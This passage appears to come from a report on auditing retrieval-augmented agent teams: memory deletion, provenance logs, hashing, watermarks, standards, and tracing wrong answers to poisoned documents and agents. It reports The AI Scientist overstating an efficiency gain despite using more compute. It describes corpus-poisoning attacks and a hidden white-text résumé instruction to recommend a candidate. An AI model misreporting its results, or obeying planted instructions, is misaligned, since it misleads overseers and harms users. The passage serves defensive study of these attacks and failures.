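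In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) measured how often deleted information could still be recovered, using secret codes instead of false claims. They gave an agent a code, had software copy it into a summary and then deleted the original message. A single question still recovered the code in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of a second set of 200. Agents that had never received the code never produced it. Deleting the summary, or rebuilding it without the message, reduced recovery to zero.

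In another test, the memory held only the separate parts of each code and a public rule for joining them. Three models still reconstructed the full codes in 62 to 99% of cases. The June calendar entry poses a similar problem. An agent can work out the 30-day period from the entry's two dates, but searching the memory for "30 days" would not find the entry.

*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) likewise found that deleting only the original record was no better than doing nothing when a summary still held a copy. Rewriting the summary, removing it, or replacing it with a redaction marker each worked. Copies can also survive outside the memory that agents search. *Forget the Lineage* mentions backups and unused database space, and notes that mem0 2.2.1 writes the text of a deleted memory into a history table. Those copies matter mostly for privacy, unless someone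 restores a backup.

### The cost of removing everything that depends on a source

To remove the error completely, software has to follow the links from a withdrawn source to every entry based on it, directly or through other entries. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with six existing memory systems that don't trace such links. In those systems, 69.8 to 94.3% of the affected entries remained available to agents after a source was gone or had changed.

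Their own method first withdraws every affected entry. It then rebuilds those worth the effort from material that is still valid, and restores them only if they pass a check. No affected entry stays in use during the process, as long as the system has recorded every link.

A few missing links do a lot of damage, because the software can't reach anything beyond a gap. When Zhao and colleagues deleted 1% of the links, 17.7% of the affected entries stayed in service, and with 5% missing, 61.8% did. If each link is missing with probability p, the chance that a chain of n links has at least one gap is

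$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The June entry is three links from the contract, so with p at 1% the software would miss it about 3% of the time. A single chain would need about 19 links for the miss rate to reach 17.7%.

The main drawback of deletion is that useful memory disappears along with the error. After a source was deleted, an attempt to rebuild every repairable entry restored only 24.6% of them on one benchmark and 5.5% on the other. Many entries could not be rebuilt without the deleted source. When a corrected source was available, the figures rose to 48.8% and 35.6%. For the notice period, it would therefore be better to register the amendment as a correction than to delete the contract, whose other clauses still apply.

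*Stashbird* (2026) loses less because it deletes a fact only when no other recorded session supports it, and hides outdated summaries until it has rewritten them. But when agents retrieve a false claim and save it again, their sessions can count as support. If the system lists the January, March and June sessions as support for the 30-day period, deleting January leaves two, and the false figure stays. The rule works only if the system also records that the March and June agents took the figure from January's note.

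## How retrieval sources are audited

To remove a false claim and everything copied from it, a company needs records made before the error was discovered. Auditors check those records and the documents behind them, ideally on a schedule and not only after a complaint. For the notice-period answer, they would examine the source document and whether it should be in the corpus, its copy in the index, the search, and the sentence that cites it.

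### Four levels of an audit

| Level | What the company records | Who can check it | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Owner, version, legal status, permission to use the document | The department responsible for it | A missing amendment, or a memo that nobody approved |
| Indexed copy | Hashes of the file and its text, ingestion date | Software, plus a person who reads a sample | Outdated text, or "50" for "60" |
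| Retrieval event | Query, filters, ranks, chunks shown | An engineer with access to the logs | An amendment in seventh place |
| Claim | The sentence and the passages it cites | Any reader who may open those passages | A citation that does not support the sentence |

The main tool for auditing sources is an inventory of every document that may enter the corpus. The entry for the 2024 amendment would list clause 14.2 as the text it changes, and the entry for the 90-day memo would name someone the auditor can ask about the memo. The inventory also covers permission. An accurate price list, for example, can still fail the audit if the supplier shared it under an agreement that forbids other uses. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, guidance from a nonprofit software-security foundation, recommends accepting data only from trusted and verified sources. This would keep out a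 stranger's memo, but a memo written in error by an authorized employee could still enter the corpus.

To check the indexed copy, a reviewer has to trace a chunk back to the original page. *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (Shanivendra, 2026) describes a system that splits 298 US tax documents into 10,491 chunks and stores a document identifier and page range with each. The system indexes only text extracted from the documents, not summaries written by a model, but it turns each table row into a sentence that repeats the column headers, so a reviewer still has to compare those sentences with the original table. A page number also doesn't show whether the rule on that page still applies.

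Some faults are visible only in the extracted text. OWASP gives the example of a résumé that contains an instruction to recommend the candidate, written in white text on a white background. A recruiter who opens the file can't see the instruction, but the indexing software extracts it. An auditor would therefore compare the page as a person sees it with the text in the index.

The log of each retrieval should include the permissions that applied to the search. FINOS, the Fintech Open Source Foundation, wants document-level access controls on every kind of query, so that a user can't reach a restricted file by searching in a different way. It also wants vector databases to offer an exact search. Many use a faster approximate search that can miss a close match. An auditor can repeat a query in exact mode to check whether the approximate search missed a chunk.

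### The audit record for one answer

Below is a complete record for the wrong answer of 30 days, with invented dates and shortened hashes.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | "What is the notice period?", September 14, 10:02 |
| Document versions | Supply contract, signed 2021; amendment to clause 14.2, signed 2024 |
| File hashes | Contract 7c1e…90ab; amendment e43f…12d8 |
| Ingestion | Both files on January 8, with the versions of the parser and embedding model |
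| Agent and query | Researcher 2, "termination notice period supply contract", no filter |
| Retriever's ranks | Clause 14.2 first, amendment ninth, 18 other chunks |
| Reranker's ranks | Clause 14.2 first, amendment seventh |
| Chunks shown | The first five, each with its hash |
| First handoff | Searcher to researcher: "clause 14.2: 30 days' written notice" |
| Second handoff | Researcher to orchestrator: "The notice period is 30 days", citing clause 14.2 |
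| Final claim | "30 days", citing clause 14.2 |

An auditor can see the amendment's rank only because the system logged all twenty candidates. If it had logged only the five chunks the researcher saw, the auditor could not tell a ranking error from a missing file.

Commercial logs may contain less than this. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to monitor and control AI systems in use, defines retrieval logging as recording the documents retrieved, the content passed to the model, and the citations the model produced. The definition doesn't mention ranks, document versions or handoffs, so a company that runs an agent team would probably have to add those itself.

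### What hashes and signatures prove

A hash function such as SHA-256 converts a file of any length into a 256-bit number. The same file always gives the same number, and changing even one character almost certainly changes it. If the company hashes the amendment when it indexes the file and gets the same number a year later, the file has not changed.

A digital signature links a hash to a person or organization. They sign the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. RAND's *Data Provenance* likewise describes using hashes to verify integrity and signatures for authentication.

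Neither a hash nor a signature can show that a text is true. If the employee who wrote the 90-day memo signs it, both will be valid even though the number is wrong. The 2021 contract would also pass, although its notice period no longer applies. A hash also covers only the data it was computed from. If the parser turned "60" into "50", the original file and the extracted text would each match their own hash, and only comparing the two texts would reveal the error.

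Hashes can also protect the log itself. OWASP asks for "detailed immutable logs of retrieval activities", and one common way to make changes visible is to chain the entries. Each new hash covers both the new entry rᵢ and the hash before it:

$$h_i=H(h_{i-1}\,\|\,r_i)$$

The symbol ∥ means the software joins the two pieces of data before hashing them. If someone later deletes the line with the amendment in seventh place, every hash from that point on stops matching. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate those hashes, so the company should regularly store the latest hash somewhere that person cannot reach.

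A signed list of the hashes of all indexed files would show what the corpus contained on a given day, including whether the amendment was in it. In September 2026, Ansari reported that none of four vendors (Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) offered cryptographic provenance for retrieval corpora. All four have tools that link answers to retrieved sources, but the model generates the citations, and they aren't tied to a copy of the source that would show tampering. A lawyer could click on such a citation and read clause 14.2 but could not prove that its wording was the same when the agent retrieved it.

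This finding covers only what the vendors sell; a company can still hash its own files. It is based on the vendors' documentation as of May 22, 2026, so it does not cover anything they added later or did not document.

Two of the vendors sign parts of an agent's work. Anthropic signs blocks of the model's reasoning, and Google signs reasoning and tool calls in its Gemini 3 models. These signatures let the vendor's software confirm that a step came from its model, but they don't give an outside auditor independent proof. A signature on a search request also doesn't show that the returned documents were unaltered.

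Ansari then rated retrieval logging against four kinds of adversary, such as a dishonest operator or user, at three levels of capability. Of the twelve combinations, Ansari rated logging fully adequate in none, partly adequate in four, inadequate in two and irrelevant in six. The ratings are one researcher's judgments, although a second rater checked seven of the survey's twenty mechanisms, chosen at random, and agreed exactly on five.

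### Routine tests

People can check a random sample of answers against the documents, but the sample has to be large enough. If 2% of answers rest on an outdated document, the chance that a sample of 50 contains at least one of them is

$$1-0.98^{50}\approx0.64$$

so reviewers would see no sign of the problem about a third of the time. They would need 149 answers for a 95% chance of seeing one.

The answer "30 days" matches clause 14.2, but a later amendment may have changed that term. Reviewers therefore also have to search for amendments, preferably without using the index that retrieved the clause.

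The known-answer queries that LlamaIndex recommends after each deployment can also run every night. A test for the notice period should check both that the answer is 60 days and that the chunks shown include the amendment. Without the second check, the agents might pass by repeating an old memory entry while the search is broken. Someone also has to keep the expected answers current. A test written in 2022 would list 30 days as the expected answer, so after the amendment it would mark the right answer as an error.

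FINOS's *RAG grounding failures*, an entry in a draft catalogue of risks for multi-agent systems, recommends acceptance tests before a system goes live and after material changes. It also recommends human feedback and automated grading by a language model. A model grader could check far more answers than people can, but it too needs access to documents beyond the retrieved chunks.

Freshness checks compare the store with the index. Software hashes every file and looks for files that have changed since ingestion, files missing from the index, and index entries whose file no longer exists. These checks need little enough compute to cover the whole store. They would detect a contract that had been edited but not re-indexed, but the link from the amendment to clause 14.2 has to come from the source inventory.

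Auditors can also plant harmless marker documents. Suppose they add a one-page contract with an invented company, Quillmark Test Ltd, and give it a 47-day notice period. They can search for Quillmark until the page appears, which shows how long new files take to become searchable. If they put the page in a restricted folder, an ordinary user's search should not return it. When they delete it, the 47-day notice period should disappear from both the index and the agents' shared memory. The name must be one that no real query would contain, and the page should state that it is a test, or an agent might include Quillmark in a list of suppliers.

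A marker tests the route documents take through the system. It doesn't show whether real documents rank well, because searching for a unique name is unusually easy.

### Auditing every claim in a report

Retrieval logs show which passages an agent received but not which passage supports which sentence. In a long report, a reader may have to reconstruct those links by hand. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that research agents should record these links while they write.

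The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them, reported an improvement in training efficiency even though its method had used 23% more computation and 18% more time. The logs recorded what the system had run but not why it had called the result an improvement, and the evaluators needed hours to reconstruct what had gone wrong.

Rasheed and colleagues propose storing the links as a graph. Each source node holds an excerpt, an address and a time. Reasoning nodes record how the agent combined sources, and claim nodes hold the sentences in the report. The links between nodes have types such as "supports" and "contradicts". Three scores then summarize the report:

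$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{\text{claims with a complete path to a source}}{\text{all claims}}$$

$$\text{Soundness}=\frac{\text{citations whose source supports the claim}}{\text{all citations}}$$

$$\text{Contradiction transparency}=\frac{\text{conflicts between sources that the system reports}}{\text{all conflicts between sources}}$$

A fourth measure, audit effort, is the average time an expert needs to verify a claim.

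Suppose a report on a company's supply contracts makes 40 claims, and 36 of them have a complete path, so coverage is 0.90. If 42 of its 50 citations support their claims, soundness is 0.84. If the sources conflict on five points and the report mentions two of them, contradiction transparency is 0.40. No single score is enough, because a report with one well-supported citation and 39 uncited claims would have a soundness of 1.

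These scores can still mislead. When the team answers "30 days" and cites clause 14.2, coverage and soundness are both 1. Contradiction transparency covers only the sources the agent retrieved. The amendment is not among them, so there is no contradiction to count.

The correct answer, "60 days" with both documents cited, could score worse because soundness tests each citation separately. The contract alone gives 30 days, and the amendment alone only replaces one number with another. Neither source supports the claim by itself, so a strict reading of the formula gives a soundness of 0 out of 2. An auditor could avoid this by testing the cited passages together, as Hirsch and colleagues did in their test of individual agents. The proposed graph can already represent the step that combines the two documents as a reasoning node.

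Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the scores with an example but do not report measurements from working systems. They also want software to check claims during writing and stop unverified ones from going further. Shanivendra's tax system similarly requires a citation for every claim and declines to answer when the evidence is weak.

### Watermarks for document owners

The owner of a document may not have access to these records. A legal publisher, for example, might license its texts to a company that runs a question-answering service. If the publisher charges for each retrieval, the company could save a copy and reuse it without paying. The publisher sees only the service's answers, in which a model has reworded the text and perhaps mixed it with other publishers' material.

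A marker document is less useful here because ordinary questions may never retrieve it, as *Rent-a-RAG* (Goultiaev Tolstokorov, Mouratidis and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper proposes DirBucket, a watermark that runs through all of an owner's documents.

DirBucket assigns each sentence to a group by its meaning, and a secret key gives each group its own direction in embedding space. A language model then writes several paraphrases of the sentence, and the software discards any whose embedding is too far from the original's. From the rest, it picks the one whose embedding lies furthest along the group's secret direction, if the gain is large enough. After a few rounds, the text still reads normally, but its embeddings share a slight bias.

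To check a service, an auditor with the key and the original documents asks it questions and cuts the answers into overlapping pieces. The software compares each piece with every owner's texts and assigns it to the best-matching owner only if the match is strong and clearly better than the second-best owner's. It drops the other pieces, then tests whether those assigned to each owner lean in that owner's secret direction.

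A single piece proves almost nothing. With embeddings of 384 numbers, unmarked text scores about 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√384, or about 0.05. If the watermark adds 0.02, the signal is well within the noise. For n independent pieces, the average lies this many standard errors above zero:

$$z=0.02\sqrt{384\,n}$$

This gives 2.0 for 25 pieces and 3.9 for 100, which would be very unlikely by chance. Real pieces overlap and are not fully independent, so evidence would build up more slowly than in this simplified version.

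In the main test, on fictional documents from several owners, the watermarking method detected misuse in every audit within 23 answers and did not falsely implicate other owners. It also worked on a second set of clinical, legal and computer-security documents. Some of the evasion methods tested hid the watermark or kept the answers good, but none did both.

The watermark can show that a service used a text, but it doesn't show whether the text is accurate or current. It also requires owners to rewrite their documents. That may be acceptable for a commentary on contract law but not for clause 14.2, where a paraphrase could change the parties' obligations. The embedding check would be weak protection against a changed number, since sentences with "30 days" and "60 days" can have very similar vectors. Because the rewritten file has a new hash, the owner also has to record which original it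 came from.

### Guidance and binding duties

Most published standards on retrieval are voluntary. The OWASP advice quoted above comes from its 2025 list of ten major risks for applications built on language models. OWASP (2026) released a new edition in August that keeps vector and embedding weaknesses as a category, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, by the security company Invicti, reports that the entry moved from eighth to ninth place with the same scope, so the 2025 advice is probably still a fair guide.

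For auditors, OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) is more practical because it consists of requirements they can test. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in three levels, with chapters on vector databases and logging. OWASP recommends at least the second level for most production systems. Another OWASP project, the Agent Control Standard, covers agents as they run. OWASP's *Resources Library* describes that standard's aim as making agents inspectable and traceable.

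FINOS, which writes for financial firms, asks developers in its draft catalogue to collect logs and traces from every layer of a multi-agent system. Its *Validate Embeddings Before Indexing* adds structural and statistical checks on new vectors. Those checks could detect a corrupted file or a crude attack, but not the 90-day memo.

The US standards agency NIST publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework on how organizations govern risk. OWASP presents AISVS as the set of technical tests to go with the framework.

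The EU's AI Act is binding, but its logging duties cover only systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, these systems must record events automatically, and the companies that provide or use them must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A tool for looking up notice periods would probably not be high-risk. The Act also doesn't specify which fields a retrieval log must contain, so a company would have to decide whether to record chunks that the search discarded.

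| Text | Binding? | Source data | Logging |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, 2025 risk list | No | Trusted sources, regular audits of the knowledge base | Detailed, immutable retrieval logs |
| OWASP, AISVS 1.0 | No | Testable requirements for vector databases | Testable requirements for logs |
| FINOS, draft catalogues | No | Validation before indexing, access control per document | Logs and traces from every layer |
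| NIST, AI framework | No | General risk management | General monitoring and documentation |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems | Detailed quality rules for training and test data | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months |

OWASP suggests using AISVS when choosing suppliers, and a customer could make this voluntary standard binding by writing its requirements into a contract. Some firms also have obligations under older laws. FINOS warns that AI systems in finance can breach existing rules on record-keeping, disclosure and suitability. A bank may therefore have to keep evidence of an answer even if no AI law requires it.

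### What an audit costs

Storage is probably the smallest expense. Suppose a team answers 10,000 questions a day and runs ten searches for each. If each search logs 20 candidates at 100 bytes each and the full text of five chunks at 2,000 bytes each, it produces 12 kilobytes, which adds up to 1.2 gigabytes a day, or about 440 gigabytes a year. Logging hashes instead of the text would cut this to about 73 gigabytes a year, but the company would have to keep every old version of every chunk, or the hashes would refer to text that no longer exists.

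Logging queries for an audit makes users' privacy harder to protect. A manager who asks about notice periods may be planning to drop a supplier, and anyone who can read the retrieval log could infer this. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring how developers train a model. FINOS warns that attackers can reconstruct source text from vectors, so saving vectors without the text is not a safe alternative.

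Short retention limits the exposure but can delete evidence an audit needs. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google keeps them for 90 days, or 60 for certain models. Vendors keep these logs to detect misuse, not to help customers audit their answers. The record of a January search would be gone by September, so the company needs to keep its own.

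An unchangeable log also conflicts with requests to delete personal data. One compromise is to keep the text in a store that allows deletion and put only hashes in the permanent log. But a short text is easy to guess from an ordinary hash, because anyone could hash "30 days", "60 days" and "90 days" and see which one matches. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this, and destroying the key later keeps anyone from using the remaining entry to recover the text.

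The main burden of an audit is likely to be reviewers' time. Rasheed and colleagues argue that graphs of claims and sources are worth building because software can check them in milliseconds per claim. They cite studies in which graphs made agents cheaper to run or better at combining facts, but lower running costs don't necessarily mean less work for auditors. If a report contains 120 claims and an expert needs four minutes for each, a full check takes eight hours, perhaps longer than writing the report by hand.

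A company can reduce that work by choosing which claims to check based on the damage an error would cause. An expert could check every termination date in the report and only a sample of the background facts. For each date, the expert would also look for later amendments, because the graph links only to documents the agents found.

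## Tracing a wrong answer to a document and an agent

When an audit or a complaint reveals a wrong answer, the investigator has to find out which text caused the error and which agent should have stopped it. Suppose five researcher agents each read ten passages, and the orchestrator tells the manager that the notice period is 90 days. Researcher 2 read the supplier's false memo and reported 90 days. Researcher 4 read the amendment and reported 60. The orchestrator received both figures and chose the wrong one without opening either document.

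The memo caused the error, but finding it does not settle which agent failed. Researcher 2 accurately reported what it had read. The orchestrator could have noticed the conflict, but whether that was its responsibility depends on the job the company gave it. If it was told only to format the report, the fault lies with whoever designed the team. An experiment can show which changes would have prevented the error, but not whose duty it was to make them. The step that such a change repairs may not be the earliest cause of the error, as *ReplayRCA* (2026) notes. This benchmark for diagnosing agent failures credits a diagnosis if acting on it repairs the run.

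### Running the team again without one passage

The most direct way to test a passage is to replay the run without it. The investigator keeps the question, the models and the other passages the same, masks one passage, and checks whether the team still answers "90 days". The effect of a passage d is

$$\text{effect}(d)=P(\text{90 days}\mid\text{all passages})-P(\text{90 days}\mid\text{all except }d)$$

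Testing 50 passages one at a time takes up to 50 replays. If only one passage is the cause, repeatedly halving the set takes about six. In the table, the memo is passage 17 and the amendment is passage 36.

| Replay | Passages masked | Answer | Remaining suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–25 | 60 days | 1–25 |
| 2 | 1–13 | 90 days | 14–25 |
| 3 | 14–19 | 60 days | 14–19 |
| 4 | 14–16 | 90 days | 17–19 |
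| 5 | 17–18 | 60 days | 17–18 |
| 6 | 17 | 60 days | 17 |

The saving is similar if the investigator reuses the notes of any researcher whose passages have not changed. A one-at-a-time test then runs one researcher and the orchestrator, so 50 tests take 100 agent runs. The six replays in the table take 15 runs.

If "90 days" disappears in a replay, the cause was among the masked passages, even if the right answer does not replace it. For example, a replay that also masked the amendment might end in "30 days" or no answer. It also helps to mask all 50 passages once at the start. If the team still answers "90 days", the figure came from somewhere else, such as a saved memory or the model itself.

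### Two passages with the same false claim

Suppose passage 43, an email read by researcher 5, repeats the memo's figure of 90 days. If either document is enough to mislead the orchestrator, masking only one of them doesn't change the answer. The formula therefore gives both an effect of zero, and testing passages one at a time would miss both passages that caused the error.

Halving fails differently. The first replay masks passages 1 to 25, which include the memo, but the email keeps the answer at 90 days, so the investigator wrongly rules out the memo. Later replays mask parts of the other half, and the answer stays at 90 days because the memo is visible again. The search ends on passage 50, which did not contribute to the wrong answer. A final replay with only passage 50 masked would expose the mistake, because the answer would still be 90 days.

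One remedy is to keep passages masked after a replay in which the answer did not change. With passages 1 to 25 masked, the search finds the email in six replays. The investigator then runs a replay with everything restored except the email, sees "90 days" again, and needs six more replays to find the memo. The total is 13 replays, compared with 1,225 to test every pair of passages.

Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide the blame instead. The calculation adds the passages to the prompt in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the result. Whichever of the memo and the email comes first gets all the blame, so each averages one half, and the other 48 passages get zero. Fifty passages have far too many orders to try, so in practice software would sample some of them. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) includes a Shapley estimate for interacting steps, though its validation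 used synthetic cases with known causes. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) says the method can reveal both redundant causes, like these two documents, and causes that work only in combination.

### Chance differences between runs

A language model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so an answer may change in a replay even if the masked passage was harmless. *ReplayRCA* cites a dataset on which simply rerunning failed tasks, with no guidance, repaired 6.90% of them. If that rate applied here, a one-at-a-time test would wrongly implicate about three of the 49 innocent passages, and the chance of implicating at least one would be

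$$1-0.931^{49}\approx0.97$$

Halving takes fewer replays, but each mistake has a larger effect. In the table, the answer should stay at 90 days in replays 2 and 4. A chance correction in either, which has a probability of about 13%, would send the search to the wrong half.

*ReplayRCA* therefore compares success rates after a changed action with success rates after a placebo, which keeps the original action. Suppose the team answers correctly in 18 of 20 replays without the memo and in 2 of 20 with every passage in place. The memo's effect is then 80 percentage points. Repeating every halving step twenty times would take 120 replays, so an investigator might use single runs for the search and repeat only the test of the passage it identifies.

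A replay also has to start from the same state as the original run, which is difficult if a web page or the index has changed since. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) separately considers whether a restored run is close enough to the original to analyze, and does not treat a close match as evidence that a proposed repair would work.

### How much of the run to repeat

An agent that reads different text may also search differently afterwards. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) warns that rerunning a whole task is expensive, and that the result is hard to interpret because later steps can diverge for reasons unrelated to the change.

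Pothuru and colleagues measured how much this matters, using a single agent that searched in several steps. They changed one fact in the results of one search, then let the agent continue searching on its own. They then tested whether four methods could identify the corrupted search in the runs that ended with a wrong answer. The figures below are for 51 runs in which the second search was corrupted.

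| Method | Correct search identified |
|---|---|
| Repair one search, keep the other results fixed | 59% |
| A language model reads the log | 49% |
| Repair one search, rerun everything after it | 14% |
| Find the first search whose results lack the right answer | 0% |

Rerunning the later steps probably did badly because it can fix the answer while identifying the wrong search as the cause. The method tries repairing the first search first. When the second search is the corrupted one, rerunning the later steps replaces it too, so the answer may improve and the method wrongly identifies the first search as the cause. Keeping the other results fixed avoids this error, although the lead of that approach over the log-reading model could be due to chance.

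In a different test, the method in the last row was 91% accurate when the fault was in the first search, because it named the first search in 96% of all failures. All four methods also received the correct answer to the question, which a real investigator may not have.

### RAGForensics

Three methods from 2025 and 2026 look for the text responsible for a wrong answer in a system with one model and one prompt. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, which starts from a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported. It retrieves the top five passages and has a language model judge whether each one pushes toward the reported answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. It removes the passages that do and searches again until it finds five that don't.

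RAGForensics judges each passage separately, so duplicates are not a problem. The memo and the email would both support "90 days", so RAGForensics should flag both.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on three kinds of attack and three sets of questions, with 50 wrong answers for each combination. It classified 97.4 to 99.6% of passages correctly, missed at most 3.2% of the false ones and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the genuine ones. Asking the model which passages it had used was less reliable, and missed 17 to 33% of the false passages in the PoisonedRAG attacks.

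However, a passage can support an answer without having caused it. A memo about another supplier might also mention 90 days without having influenced the team. RAGForensics doesn't replay the run to check each passage, but Zhang and colleagues suggest removing all the flagged passages and asking the question again. If the wrong answer comes back, they conclude that an attack did not cause it. RAGForensics also works only for attacks that aim at one particular wrong answer.

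The software would need to handle outdated documents carefully. For the wrong answer "30 days", it would probably flag clause 14.2, which is the right place to look. But the clause is genuine contract text, so the software should not delete it automatically.

### RAGCharacter

*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) applies replay to the words inside a passage. Its system, RAGCharacter, saves the exact prompt during the original run. After someone reports a wrong answer, it first tries the shortcut of masking that answer's words in the highest-ranked passage that contains them. If the wrong answer persists, it masks whole passages, then sentences, then phrases, and finally halves the best phrase to find a shorter one that still affects the answer.

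By default, the method tests up to five passages, five sentences and twelve phrases, and makes up to six halving steps. That is about 30 tests per round, with at most three rounds. Text masked in one round stays masked in the next, so the method can handle two copies of a claim but could run out of rounds with four.

Cui and Liu measured how well the text RAGCharacter marked overlapped with the false text an attacker had inserted, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Across five attacks, the average was 0.86 to 0.98 on one set of questions and 0.69 to 0.96 on a harder one. RAGCharacter finds one piece of text by matching the words of the wrong answer and another by replay. The scores are for the word match, so they are little evidence of how well replay worked. The test also included only wrong answers that matched an inserted claim, which suits word matching. GPT-5-mini produced such an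 answer in only 3 to 10% of cases, mostly because it declined to answer.

Cui and Liu acknowledge that their method may favor attacks that state the wrong answer openly. The method also analyzes only the saved prompt. If the company removes the memo and searches again, the email might move into the top five, and analyzing the old prompt would not reveal that.

### TRACE

TRACE doesn't need a reported error, because it checks the retrieved passages before the model answers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, use the fact that attackers often plant several documents that all push the same answer. The method takes the phrase y, "Yes, the answer is:", and calculates how strongly each token in a passage affects the model's probability of writing it:

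$$\text{influence}(x_i)=\left\|\nabla_{x_i}\log P(y\mid x_{1:n})\right\|_2$$

Here xᵢ is the vector for one token, and a large value means a small change to the token would greatly change the probability. If the same influential words appear in several passages, TRACE repeats the calculation with those words in place of y. It raises an alarm if influential words still recur. The calculation requires access to the model's internal parameters, so a company cannot run it on a model it reaches only through a vendor's service.

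In a balanced setting, TRACE detected 88% of attacks on average and raised a false alarm for 13% of clean questions. False alarms would matter most where attacks are rare. If attackers targeted one question in 1,000, TRACE would raise about 149 false alarms for every real attack it caught. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using TRACE as a first screen, followed by a closer check.

TRACE also can't distinguish passages that agree on a correct answer from passages that agree on a false one. On 17 questions for which several genuine passages gave the correct answer, it raised an alarm in 39% of tests. It would probably miss a single false memo, because no second passage would repeat its claim.

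| | RAGForensics | RAGCharacter | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Question, wrong answer, corpus and retriever | Question, wrong answer, saved prompt and model | Question, retrieved passages and the model's parameters |
| What it finds | Passages that support the wrong answer | Words within a passage | Signs of an attack, and often the attacker's answer |
| Reported accuracy | 97–99.6% of passages classified correctly | Overlap of 0.69–0.98 | 88% of attacks detected, 13% false alarms |
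| Cost per question | 5–17 seconds | About 30 tests per round | 1–9 seconds |
| Main assumption | Support implies responsibility | A few short pieces of text are to blame | Several passages push the same answer |

The times come from Chen and colleagues, who ran RAGForensics and TRACE on the same three models. They report that TRACE also usually detected more attacks, but they used TRACE's most sensitive setting and didn't compare false alarms. The accuracy figures in the table aren't directly comparable because each method had a different task.

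### Assigning a failure to an agent and a step

Research on agent failures has developed separately and mostly doesn't identify which document was false. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao et al., 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one at which correcting one action would have turned the failure into a success. The responsible agent is the one that acted at that step.

In the 90-day case, this rule would probably assign responsibility to researcher 2, because a further search for amendments would have prevented the error before the orchestrator acted. Other rules could give a different result. *VerifyMAS* (2026) allows several responsible agents and excludes any that merely followed a faulty one, whereas *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) instructs a model to choose the single most responsible mistake. Part of the disagreement between methods may therefore come from different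 definitions of "responsible", which better models would not resolve.

The usual benchmark is Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), the runs come from two agent systems using GPT-4o, now an old model. *DeFA* (2026) reports results for a common baseline, in which a language model reads the log one step at a time. Across three models, this baseline named the right agent in 41 to 47% of runs and the exact step in 22 to 27%. It came within three steps of the right step in about 60%.

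Naming the agent is easier than naming the step because an agent may act many times in one run. A method can therefore choose the wrong step and still happen to name the right agent, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out. Newer methods reportedly outperform the baseline. In Xia and colleagues' AgentLocate, one model proposes an agent and a step, and several others review the proposal and vote, with more confident votes counting more. But the reviewers see the proposal before voting, so their agreement is weaker evidence than separate judgments would be. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) claims the best step accuracy on Who&When, but it also found step accuracy well below agent accuracy for every method it tested.

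Some of these scores depend on giving the model the correct answer, which an investigator might not have. *CoLFA* (2026) does this on Who&When, while *BLADE* (2026) withholds the answer from every method it compares. An investigator who knows that the period is 60 days can look for the first agent that wrote something else. One who doesn't know has to work out which agent's figure is wrong.

The labels can also be uncertain, because people have to decide afterwards which step was decisive, and Xia and colleagues note that annotators often disagree. A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids this problem by creating failures deliberately. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's developers inserted one error into each successful run and kept only the runs that then failed, which gave them 12,326 cases with a known cause. This method establishes where the error entered, but not whether a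 later agent should have caught it.

### Both questions in one team

None of these tests requires a method to find both the false document and the responsible agent in a team that runs its own searches. Pothuru and colleagues' experiment had a working retriever and a known fault, but only one agent. Hirsch and colleagues traced citation errors through teams that searched the web, but did not check whether the pages were true. Xia and colleagues tested poisoned-text tracing methods on general agent failures and found them ineffective, since many of those failures come from small missteps rather than planted text.

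An investigator could combine the two approaches by working backward. Replay on the orchestrator's prompt would identify researcher 2's note, and replay on researcher 2's prompt would then identify the memo. The procedure is plausible, but its accuracy is unknown, and errors could add up. If each stage were right 80% of the time, independently of the other, both would be right 64% of the time.

A proper test would plant a false document in a searchable corpus, record which agents retrieved it, and give each agent a written duty to check certain things. The experimenters would then know which document and which agent were responsible for a wrong answer before trying to trace the error.

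### When the logs are incomplete

Replay needs the full prompts, and many companies won't have saved them. What an investigator can conclude then depends on which records survive.

| What survives | What the investigator can conclude | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts, messages and model versions | Which passages changed the answer, if repeated replays agree | Which agent had a duty to check |
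| Passages and messages, but the model is no longer available | Who read the memo, and who first wrote "90 days" | Whether the memo changed the answer |
| Messages only | Who first wrote "90 days" | Whether the figure came from a document or the agent invented it |
| Final answer and today's corpus | Which documents now support "90 days" | Whether any agent read them |
| Final answer only | Only that the answer is wrong | The document and the agent |

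In the second case, the investigator could replay the prompts on a newer model, but that would show only how the newer model reacts to the memo. In the fourth case, finding no document that contains "90 days" proves little, because someone may have since deleted the memo.

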